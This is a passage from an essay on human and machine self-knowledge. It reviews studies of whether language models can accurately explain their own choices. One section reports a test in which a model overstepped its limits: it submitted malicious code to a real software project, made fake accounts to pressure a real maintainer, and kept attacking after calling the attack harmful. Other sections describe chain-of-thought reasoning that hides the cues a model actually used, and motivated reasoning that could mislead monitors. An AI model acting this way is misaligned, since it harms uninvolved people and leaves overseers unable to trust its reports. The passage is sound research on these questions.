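2. Choosing a method is itself a choice, which the person makes by some further method.
3. Nobody can go through infinitely many levels before adding milk to their tea.
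4. So there is always a highest method that the person did not choose.
5. The choice made by that method is therefore not free, and neither is any choice below it.

Johnson-Laird accepts the fourth step. He says the levels could in theory go on forever, but people have to act, so at some point a method simply comes to mind. He has to reject the first step to keep his conclusion.

He could say that a choice is free if the person was *able* to consider another method, whether or not she did. A woman who always adds milk out of habit can stop and ask herself whether she would like lemon today. As far as anyone knows, a rat pressing a lever for food it doesn't want can't ask itself whether to keep relying on habit. This version needs no highest chooser and allows freedom to come in degrees. It resembles McCarthy's account of "I can, but I won't", except that the options now include ways of deciding.

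But it weakens the claim. Suppose a man always follows his wife's advice and it never occurs to him to do anything else. He is able to follow his own preference, and would if he thought of it, but he doesn't choose whether he thinks of it. Many compatibilists would be satisfied with this much freedom. Someone who wants people to be the ultimate source of their choices would not, because the objection then applies to whatever makes the idea come to mind.

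Hills rejects the idea of levels with something at the top. He argues that an agent doesn't need another agent inside it, because the parts of a system can control one another. An enzyme can regulate the gene that encodes it. Similarly, a person trying to think of somewhere to eat directs the search through her memory, and what she remembers changes what she looks for next. The systems that Haruno and Daw each describe already show that several models can share control without an inner person to supervise them.

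This removes the inner person, but it doesn't show that anyone chose how the parts would affect one another. Hills thinks people do shape this, because they build their identity while deliberating. He even claims that healthy people always make the choice most consistent with the identity they construct in the process. That seems too strong. A man who shouts at his children after thinking about it may later say truthfully that it was unlike him, which is hard to explain on Hills's account.

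The regress is also relevant to the feeling of freedom. While someone is choosing, she is always using at least one method she has not considered. Adding that method to her self-model helps only briefly, because she will then use another method to evaluate it. This gives a reason to expect a gap in what people know about their choices *as they make them*. Like the limits on self-prediction, it doesn't explain why the gap would remain afterwards.

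Johnson-Laird offers no evidence that people feel freer when they move up a level. Lau's finding that easy choices feel freer suggests they may not, since someone who has to think about how to decide between milk and lemon may be finding the decision difficult.

### Explaining why one process was in charge

An agent can therefore have an accurate model of the process that made a choice but no model of why that process was the one used. For example, suppose a version of the delivery robot uses Daw's rule and has taken route A for months, but roadworks began there yesterday. Planning takes the roadworks into account, but the stored value of route A doesn't yet reflect them.

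| | Planning's estimate (uncertainty) | Habit's estimate (uncertainty) | Estimate the robot uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.5 (0.04) | 0.8 (0.02) | 0.8 |
| Route B | 0.7 (0.03) | 0.4 (0.06) | 0.7 |

Habit is less uncertain about A and planning is less uncertain about B, so the robot compares 0.8 with 0.7. If it always takes the route with the higher value, it takes A and gets stuck. (In the model of Daw and colleagues, it would only be more likely to take A.)

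If the robot's self-model includes planning but not habit, the robot may report that A looked quicker, which is a confabulation. If the self-model includes both, the robot can correctly report that it took A out of habit. But an engineer who knows about the roadworks will want to know why it relied on habit today. The robot could answer her only if its self-model also included the uncertainties and the rule for comparing them.

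The engineer needs that answer to prevent the mistake from happening again. Adding more facts about traffic to the planning system wouldn't change the robot's choice, because the robot doesn't use the planning system's estimate for route A. She has to change the rule, or make the habit's estimate more uncertain when conditions change.

People can often explain how they made a choice but not why they made it that way. In the study by Morris and colleagues, many of the people choosing homes could describe their whole method correctly. But someone can know that they compared homes only by size without knowing why they didn't compare them in some other way. Similarly, a man who drives to his old office on a Saturday and says "I did it out of habit" is usually right, but he may still be puzzled that he did it.

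In *Self-Models and Self-Consciousness*, Minsky suggests that when Joan has no good model of how she does something, she may call it unintentional and beyond her control. Or she may insist that she was in control and say she used her free will, which he translates as having no good theory of what made her do it. He doesn't say what determines which she will choose. It may depend on which self-model she is using. If she thinks of herself as decisive, an unexplained decision to leave her job may seem to her like an act of will, but if she thinks of herself as anxious, it may seem like panic.

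### Several characters in one language model

If Minsky is right about sub-personalities, one of them could make a choice and another could explain it. Joan might accept a job while thinking about money and explain her decision that evening while thinking about her friends. Minsky warned that whichever sub-personality is in control may present its own goals as those of the "genuine" person.

Something similar can happen in language models, which can play many characters. Developers train most chatbots to play one of them, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of several language models as they played a wide range of characters. The main difference between the patterns was how close each was to the assistant's. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant's pattern, the model became more likely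 to identify itself as someone or something else.

The models sometimes moved away from the assistant character without any such push. This tended to happen when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked a model to reflect on its own processes. So asking a language model to explain itself at length may change which character gives the explanation. The model could in principle still describe its earlier choice correctly in a different voice, since the finding is about character and not accuracy.

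A language model can also have separate knowledge of its different characters. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways without describing the behaviour to them. When they trained different characters to behave differently, the models could describe one character's behaviour without confusing it with another's.

The word "you" is then ambiguous in a question such as "Why did you recommend that investment?" Suppose a model recommends a risky investment while playing a reckless trader, and a user later asks the assistant why. The assistant may answer that it weighed the risks carefully, which would accurately describe how the assistant usually chooses but not how the trader chose. To test for this, researchers could ask the model to explain the recommendation once while it is still playing the trader and once after it returns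 to being the assistant, then compare both explanations with what actually influenced the recommendation.

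## Can language models explain their own choices?

To check an explanation like the assistant's, researchers need a separate way of finding out what influenced the choice. This is easier with a language model than with a person, because researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times with one detail changed, train it to have a preference they chose, or alter the numbers inside it. They have found that models often explain their choices wrongly, but training can make the explanations much more accurate on narrow tasks.

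A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts human text well, and further training turns it into a chatbot. Much of the text it learns from consists of people explaining how they chose a flat, did a sum or lost their temper. A model can therefore learn what an explanation usually sounds like without learning anything about how it makes its own choices. Nisbett and Wilson thought something similar about their participants, whose explanations seemed to come from common beliefs about what influences people.

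### Explanations that leave out the cue

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what led to its answer. When they added text to questions to suggest a particular answer, the models' answers shifted towards it, but their step-by-step reasoning (their "chain of thought") did not mention the suggestion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which summarises this work, adds that later models built for long reasoning did the same. Some even wrote that they saw no hint while demonstrably using it.

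These models resemble the shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right and never mentioned position. But leaving out a cause is weaker evidence of being unable to report it than denying it would be. The models used the chain of thought to reach an answer, and nobody had asked them to list everything that affected them. A person who works through a crossword clue aloud doesn't usually mention that a friend whispered the answer, though she could if someone asked. So Turpin's result shows that models often don't report an influence, but it doesn't show that they are unable to.

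### Adding one way and explaining another

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which someone asked a model how it got its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

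When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of doing arithmetic internally.

The model's explanation would be a good justification, since the school method does show that the answer is 95. The hiring panel member likewise defended a preference instead of explaining it. Whether the model's explanation is a confabulation depends on whether a model can be sincere, but it includes steps that the researchers did not find.

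The researchers might have missed them, because the tracing method captures only a fraction of what a model computes, according to Anthropic. But the two processes they found seem to be real. In another task that required the same addition, they replaced the part that adds 6 and 9 with one that adds 9 and 9, and the last digit of the answer changed as expected.

The example also suggests a fairer way to test models, which is to use preferences that nobody has written about. Human text contains thousands of descriptions of carrying the 1 and hardly any of the method Claude used, so imitation led Claude to the wrong explanation. But imitation may lead a model to the right explanation for its choice of flat, because most people like light and space and the model probably favours them too.

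### Choosing a flat for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such preferences at random. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of the same kind, such as two flats for Macbeth. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. An option's score was the sum of its attributes, each put on a common scale and multiplied by its weight. The character always chose the option with the higher score. The following table gives an example with made-up numbers.

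| Attribute | Macbeth's hidden weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling height | 90 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Natural light | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Quiet | −70 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Walkability | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | −31 | 47 |

This Macbeth takes flat B, which is small, dark and noisy. Nobody could guess that from knowing what people usually want.

Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples didn't include the weights behind those choices. The researchers then gave the models new pairs of options and calculated which weights best predicted their choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices.

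The table gives the correlations.

| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights and the weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights used and the untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The second row compares the reports with the weights the models actually used rather than the hidden weights, which the models had learned imperfectly. The last row rules out common sense as the main source of the reports. If the models had been guessing what a typical buyer wants, the versions that had never seen the characters' choices should have done about as well.

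For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The result is close to the average of 0.80 that Morris's team found for people choosing homes, though those people had no training in reporting.

The improvement also carried over to 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because the models presumably used common sense to decide what Jean Valjean would like and could have used it again to work out what to report. Training may then have taught them little more than how to use a scale from −100 to 100.

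Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose as Macbeth might also have made the models more likely to give the right numbers when asked about Macbeth. Their reports would then be accurate but might not be grounded.

### Choices first, reports later

Atkinson and colleagues used the same kind of task to look for grounding inside the model. They trained models from the Qwen3 family, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect, and saved copies of the largest one during training. They trained that model to make choices and gave it no training in reporting.

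| | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Do its choices follow the hidden weights? | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Do its reports match its choices? | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The early copy is like the delivery robot that left its own habit out of its self-model. The copy reliably used the weights when it chose, but they hardly affected its reports. From the early copy to the later one, the model's choices improved slightly and its reports improved greatly, although nobody had shown it an example of a report.

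Learning to choose well doesn't guarantee accurate reports. In a comparison of five sizes of Qwen3, all but the smallest reported more accurately than chance before training, probably because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. All five learned to choose about equally well, with correlations of around 0.9, but only the largest began to report accurately again after an initial fall in accuracy. Two of the smaller models ended up with negative correlations between their reports and their choices, so they tended to report liking what they avoided. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this.

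The early copy may also have had more information than it could report directly. When the researchers let the model reason in writing before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. Perhaps it worked through some hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them, much as Carruthers thinks people interpret their own inner speech. But this was a single run, and the researchers didn't test how the reasoning helped.

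### Where a model stores a preference

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The largest Qwen3 model has 64. Atkinson and colleagues left the original model unchanged and attached a small set of trainable numbers, called an adapter, to each layer. Everything the model learned about Macbeth and the others was in the adapters, so the researchers could remove them layer by layer and see when its behaviour changed.

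They found that the late copy relied on adapters about five or six layers earlier than the early copy did. This suggested that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough. The model already had some mechanism for putting preferences into words before its training on Macbeth. If that mechanism operates in the middle layers, a preference stored in later layers can still affect the choice between A and B, but not the report.

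The copy that reports better holds the preference in earlier layers, but the two copies differ in other ways that could explain its better reports. So the researchers controlled the preference's position directly by training only some layers of a 40-layer model, which had failed to report accurately when they trained all its layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between its reports and choices was about zero or negative, so having fewer adapters to train doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

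They repeated part of the work on Gemma-4, a family of models from Google. A large Gemma-4 model that reported accurately also relied on earlier layers. But in this family, reports either improved together with choices or stayed inaccurate. They did not lag behind choices and then catch up. The evidence that early storage helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that models typically learn to choose first and report later. The results also don't explain why training moved the preference to earlier layers.

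### Do the choice and the report share a cause?

If a report is grounded, the parts of the model that matter for choosing should also matter for reporting. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained two small adapters for each of 32 new characters and attached one to the early copy and the other to the late copy. Both copies chose well with their adapters, but only the late copy reported accurately.

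The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. This gives two lists of scores, which they compared using cosine similarity:

> similarity = (*c*₁*r*₁ + *c*₂*r*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *c* × length of *r*)

Here *c* is the list of scores for choosing, *r* is the list for reporting, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. Suppose an adapter has three parts, whose scores for choosing are 3, 1 and 0. If their scores for reporting are 2, 2 and 0, the similarity is 0.89, because largely the same parts are involved in both. If the reporting scores are 0, 1 and 3, the similarity is only 0.10.

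The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Layer 38 was the most important layer for reporting in both groups. It was also the most important for choosing in the accurate reporters, but in the inaccurate ones that was layer 49, which fits the idea that the preference arrived too late. The researchers also switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how well it did the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

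The measure can therefore separate the two groups without anyone reading the reports. This would be useful when researchers cannot independently check what a model reports about itself. But the measure is less reliable for a single model, because the similarities varied widely within each group. If the similarities in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly picked accurate reporter would have a higher similarity than a randomly picked inaccurate one about 82 per cent of the time.

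All the accurate reporters were also built on the late copy and all the inaccurate ones on the early copy, so the measure might partly reflect some other difference between the copies. Atkinson and colleagues checked this by comparing 100 characters within the early copy, which reported some characters' preferences more accurately than others'. Across these characters, similarity correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.20).

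The experiment supports grounding in a limited sense. It suggests that in models that report their preferences accurately, the same stored preference influences both the choice and the report. But the report need not reflect other influences on a particular choice. If the model also slightly favoured whichever flat came first, it could report Macbeth's weights perfectly and still be unable to explain why it had picked flat A in a close case, like the delivery robot.

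### What would happen without the hint?

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of single answers rather than general preferences. They asked a model how its answer to a question would change without a particular part of the question, the cue, such as a hint that the answer is A. The explanation counts as accurate if it correctly predicts whether the answer changes when the researchers remove the cue and, if so, what the new answer is.

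In this removed-cue measure, two predictions together form an explanation. A model that correctly predicts it would answer A with the hint and B without it has identified something that affected its answer. In principle, it could do this as Minsky's self-describing machine would, by working out what it would do in each case and comparing the results.

The measure can miss a real reason, though. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because of the forecast, but would have taken it anyway when she saw the clouds. Removing the forecast wouldn't change what she did, even though it was her reason. Similarly, a model may rely on a hint even when it would have reached the same answer without it. A correct prediction also doesn't show how a hint affected the answer. The model may have deferred to the user, or the hint may have led it to reconsider the question.

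Without training, the main model in the study, Qwen3-8B, did badly. Even with a few examples to follow, only 14 to 18 per cent of its explanations were correct, depending on the task. Guo and colleagues therefore recorded its answers with and without each cue, wrote the correct explanations, and trained it to produce them. Training a model on one task tends to change how it does others, so they also penalised it for changing its ordinary answers. The training minimised the average of:

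> −log P(recorded explanation) + λ × KL(original answers, current answers)

The first term is small when the model gives the recorded explanation a high probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current probabilities of the answers are from the original ones. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the original model chose A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and the model now gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.08. If it now gives A 0.2 and B 0.8, the divergence is 0.58. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Guo and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0, which removes the penalty for changing the answer probabilities.

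### Explanations that keep up with changed behaviour

Even with the penalty, the model's ordinary answers changed somewhat during training, which made it possible to test whether its explanations follow its own current behaviour. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the recorded explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. By the end of training, the model answers B with or without the hint. If it has only learned to imitate the recorded explanations, it will still predict a change. If its explanations follow its current behaviour, it will predict no change, even though the researchers trained it to predict one.

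On all three tasks, the explanations followed the new behaviour more often than the old when the two differed.

| Task | Cue | Explanations that matched the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice questions | A hint that names an answer | 79% |
| Judging who is at fault in a story | An instruction that frames the story in the first or third person | 82% |
| Complying with or refusing a request | A description of the user's role | 63% |

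Without the penalty, the explanations instead matched the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues also ruled out that the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, by checking that it was no easier for another model to learn.

They think the penalty matters because it keeps the recorded explanations mostly true of the model during training. The model can then fit them by connecting its explanations to its own behaviour. If its behaviour drifts too far, that connection produces wrong answers, and memorising the explanations works better. In one experiment, they rewrote the training explanations at every step so that a fixed share matched the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70 per cent matched and disappeared at 60 per cent or below.

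Other results fit this theory less well. The threshold applied only at a fairly high learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At a lower rate, wrong explanations did little harm. Raising the rate made the model's behaviour drift much further from the original, which should have weakened the effect, but the effect became stronger. The effect also persisted when the researchers used explanations recorded from a different model, Llama, although overall accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. Llama's explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53 per cent of questions. The evidence that the penalty helps is therefore clearer than the reason it helps.

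The researchers also found signs that the model's answer and explanation share a cause. They copied small pieces of the model's internal activity from one question to another and measured how this changed both. In the model trained with the penalty, pieces that strongly affected one usually affected the other in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89). The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original. But these correlations are for the answer the model gives with the cue present. The explanation is also about the answer it would give without the cue, and for that answer the link was weaker and appeared only when copying in one direction.

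The trained model could also explain behaviour it had learned from other data. Guo and colleagues taught it set answers to nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a certain crystal, but never showed it how to explain them. It correctly explained 90.5 per cent of these answers and 79.8 per cent of its answers to new nonsense questions. It nearly always followed the hint on the new questions, so the hard part was predicting the arbitrary answer it would have given without the hint.

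Developers often train a model for one purpose and accidentally change it in other ways. Training a model to be friendlier, for example, can also make it more inclined to agree with users. In four experiments with more realistic training data, the models' explanations again reflected such changes. Developers might therefore be able to use a model's explanations to find changes they had not noticed.

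But the settings are very narrow. Each of these models learned about one kind of cue, and the researchers chose which cue to ask about. Atkinson's models were designed to have preferences that were weighted sums of five attributes. When a model writes an essay or recommends an investment, nobody has a complete list of what might have influenced it, so there is no similar way to check its reports.

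### Models without special training

Most models in use have not been trained in these ways. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested four families of models on choices between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. The researchers used a model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, and these weights correctly predicted 80 per cent of its new choices. When asked which attribute mattered most, the model gave the answer implied by the weights only 61 per cent of the time.

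This is better than chance, but by less than it may seem. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so at most three of the four could favour the chosen one. A model that named one of those at random would be right at least a third of the time. But when the researchers replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models almost never named it. Some of the mismatches may also come from the researchers' weights, which mispredict a fifth of the choices and so can't always identify the true cause.

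Broader self-descriptions are no more reliable. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how 25 models described themselves in response to statements about four personality traits with how they behaved in scenarios based on those statements. The descriptions poorly predicted the models' behaviour, and often did not even predict which models would show more of a trait than others.

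Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, returned to the problem Turpin had raised, but they told the models to end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on. They counted a user's suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but no more than once in four tries without it. They counted the suggestion as making no difference if the model gave that answer at least three times in four without it. They left out cases in between.

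They tested eleven models they classed as frontier models. Nine credited an influential suggestion only 1 to 31 per cent of the time. The other two credited suggestions more freely, but often wrongly. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71 per cent of the cases where it had mattered and 65 per cent of those where it hadn't. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55 and 23 per cent. Averaging the share of influential suggestions it credited (55 per cent) with the share of the others it rightly left out (77 per cent) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.66, the best of the eleven. Guessing would score 0.50.

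These failures matter because a user can see that the model agrees with her, but not whether it would have agreed without knowing her opinion. If it would have, its answer gives her some independent support, but otherwise it only repeats what she already thinks.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models on their own answers, changing only the final line so that it correctly named what the answer had depended on. The models' scores, which had ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. A model trained instead to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in its final answer. An accurate account in the reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to the final answer, which is the part the user reads.

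The skill didn't generalise by itself either. When the researchers trained a model only on users' suggestions, it became worse at crediting other sources, such as search results. Training on four kinds of source worked better, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds the model hadn't been trained on. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also trained models on several kinds of question about themselves, and found that they generalised better after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Neither study claims that the models introspect.

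Larger models may need less help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change, which tests whether they know what the verdict depends on. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. That trend must soon level off, since no rate can exceed 100 per cent. Frontier models also did poorly in Zhou's test, which suggests that size alone isn't enough for every kind of self-explanation.

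### An answer the tests leave out

None of the experiments on hidden weights, removed cues or suggestions let a model say that it didn't know what had determined its choice. Atkinson and colleagues told their models to reply with only five numbers. Guo's models had to predict whether the answer would change, and Zhou's had to name a source or write "none". So when the early Qwen3 copy chose using weights it couldn't report, it had to give wrong ones.

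The missing-model account predicts that people in this position will say the choice was open. The delivery robot could more carefully have reported that something it had no record of had settled the choice. Researchers could add both answers to the hidden-preference test and give it to the early and late copies. If the early copy more often reported an unknown cause, its self-model would at least include the fact that something was missing. If it gave five confident numbers anyway, it would be more like the man who cited a pair of earrings to explain his choice of photograph.

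## How can the self-model of an AI system be tested?

Letting a model answer "I don't know" when asked what settled its choice would make these experiments fairer. But people also write that they don't know why they chose something, so a model could learn from their writing when that answer sounds right. A convincing self-report may draw on something inside the model that also produced the choice. The model may also have inferred the answer from evidence available to anyone, repeated what people usually say, or followed a hint in the question. No single test rules out all the alternatives, so researchers use several.

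| Test | What researchers do | What a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the model's reports with its choices | The report is simply wrong |
| Privileged access | Compare the model's reports with an observer's | The model relies on evidence anyone could use |
| Grounding | Change something inside the model and see whether the report changes | The report would have been the same whatever happened inside |
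| Stability | Change the wording and leave everything else alone | The report only follows the wording |
| Masking | Mix real internal changes with pretended ones | The model always claims to notice a change, or infers one from its own odd output |

### Checking reports against choices

An engineer who checks the delivery robot's invented weights against a year of ordinary trips will find no mistakes, because the robot takes route A every day out of habit and the weights always favour A too.

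Now suppose a flood closes A for one day and the robot has to take B. The next morning B has the extra point for being the last route taken and wins 8.0 to 6.5, so the robot takes B again, and keeps taking it. The invented weights predicted every choice correctly before the flood, but they still predict A, so the explanation is now wrong every day, although the robot's way of choosing hasn't changed.

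A useful comparison therefore needs situations in which rival explanations predict different choices, and these may never arise in ordinary use. The hidden-preference experiment creates them by giving characters tastes that nobody would guess, and the removed-cue experiment does so by taking away the hint.

### A model that attacked after calling the attack harmful

Inaccurate reports matter more when a model can do damage. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, but the model described the people it was attacking as simulated.

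Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the moment just before the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. They added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs, they then let the model continue for up to 50 steps, with another program inventing the results so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

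With about four additions, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every run, including those with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, the models said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

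The questions were about the world rather than the models themselves, so the answers don't show that the models have inaccurate self-models. In Minsky's terms, a system would use its model of the world to answer "Would this harm a real person?" and its self-model to answer "Would you do it?" A smoker who admits that cigarettes are harmful while lighting one hasn't misdescribed herself. Mythos 5 would have misdescribed itself only if it had also predicted that it would stop. The researchers could test its self-model by pausing the run at the same moment and asking what it was about to do.

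The study does bear on how Mythos 5 explained its behaviour. Someone who read its reasoning might conclude that it attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. But the edited summaries changed its answers about the maintainer without changing whether it attacked, so the attack doesn't seem to have depended on that belief. (The model may have assumed one thing while working and answered another when questioned, so this isn't certain.)

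Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for the belief. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they found in the models' answers supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that would let it finish its task acceptably. If they are right, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may excuse the model's behaviour because of a confabulation.

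### What the usual measures of accuracy assume

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing measures of accuracy don't suit the self-explanations of language models. Many of these measures involve removing the words that an explanation cites and checking whether the answer changes. This works well only if the model is fairly consistent.

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Suppose a model answers A in 70 per cent of runs with a hint and 40 per cent without it, and otherwise answers B. The explanation "A with the hint, B without it" correctly describes its usual answers. But if a researcher runs each version once, both predictions will come true only 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6), so the correct explanation will look wrong more often than right.

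Removing a comma from the prompt may change a model's answer, and so may asking the model to explain itself. If removing a comma changes 10 per cent of answers and removing a word the model cited changes 12 per cent, the researcher has learned very little about that word's influence.

Sometimes a large change also has no effect. A model may still label a text as positive after someone has deleted every word that expressed a feeling. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can show that the explanation was wrong, since the cited words made no difference. But a text with so many words missing may also make a model refuse to answer or rely on what it learned in training, and then we learn little from its behaviour about how it handled the original text.

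These objections are mostly reasons to measure better. Researchers can run each version many times, compare the explanation with how often each answer occurs, and use irrelevant edits as a baseline. Zhou and colleagues partly did this by running each question four times without the user's suggestion. The hidden-preference experiments also avoid much of the problem, because they estimate a model's weights from many complete choices without deleting anything.

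Herrewijnen and colleagues also claim that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. This seems too strong as a claim about all models, because Atkinson's team found signs that in some trained models the same stored preference influences both the choice and the report. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend judging explanations partly by whether they help people make decisions. But they add that nobody can safely act on an inaccurate explanation, so accuracy still needs to be measured.

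### Can another model predict it just as well?

An accurate self-report may still rest on evidence that anyone could use. Nisbett and Wilson addressed this by comparing people's reports with observers' guesses, and Felix Binder and colleagues ran the first comparable test on language models in 2024. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to imagined questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first one's answers, using a record of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the record didn't contain, but it had this advantage only on fairly simple tasks.

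The main objection is that the second model may have been a poor observer. Models with similar training tend to answer alike, and no other model is exactly like the first. The first model might therefore predict its answers better just by treating them as typical. Similarly, a man may guess his own taste in films better than his neighbour can because he thinks everyone shares it.

A fairer observer would be nearly identical to the model being tested. In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues made this kind of comparison using questions about grammar and word prediction. They checked whether a model's answers about language matched its own internal probabilities better than those of a very similar model, and found no sign that they did. Song's team also raised the objection about inferring a model's temperature from its text.

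These results don't directly contradict Binder's, because Binder's team trained their models to predict themselves and Song's team didn't. The disagreement is partly about whether privileged access appears without such training. On the evidence so far, it is safer to assume that a model lacks privileged access until a test with a closely matched observer shows otherwise.

Even if a model predicts its own choices clearly better than the observer does, it might not know why it would make them. It could predict a choice by imagining the question, working through it and noting the answer, as Minsky's self-describing machine would. No observer could do this without a copy of the model, so the model would have privileged access to what it would choose. Similarly, a woman can picture a menu and discover that she would order the soup without realising that the cold room would influence her.

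The delivery robot lacks even the first kind of access. Its self-model predicts B every day. A second machine that learned from a log covering the flood could work out that the robot repeats its last route, and would then predict nearly every trip correctly. The robot predicts its own choices less accurately than the second machine does, even though the cause of those choices is in the robot's own memory.

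### Planting a concept

Suppose an engineer gives the robot a better self-model that includes the extra point, but stores it as a separate copy of the program's numbers. The robot's reports will always match its choices, and nobody without access to its memory will describe those choices more accurately. But if the engineer changes the weights in the program to 0.9 and 0.1, the robot will still report 0.5 and 0.5. Its earlier reports were accurate but not grounded, and the engineer could discover this only by changing something inside the robot.

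Lindsey used the same idea on language models. A researcher finds a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as the ocean, and adds it to the network during an unrelated conversation. She then asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Because she knows which concept she added, she can check the model's answer.

Ferrara (2026) reviews this work in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* and writes that models can sometimes report that something unusual has happened and occasionally name the concept. In a hundred runs where Lindsey planted no concept, the commercial models he tested never claimed to notice anything. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare, though the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

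Later experiments found that models detect a planted concept far more reliably than they identify it. Some results suggest that detection hardly depends on which concept was planted. This is like knowing there is something in your shoe but not whether it is a stone or a coin. Detection alone is a form of self-knowledge, but it wouldn't let a model explain a choice, because an explanation has to name the cause.

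Some of the apparent detection may also be false, because planting a concept can make a model more inclined to answer yes to any question. If planting a concept raised the rate of "yes, I notice something" by 30 percentage points, but also raised the rate of yes answers to silly questions by 20, only 10 points would be possible evidence of noticing. Models are also poor at distinguishing a change to their internal activity from a change to the text they are reading, so they may be detecting that something is odd without representing it as something about themselves.

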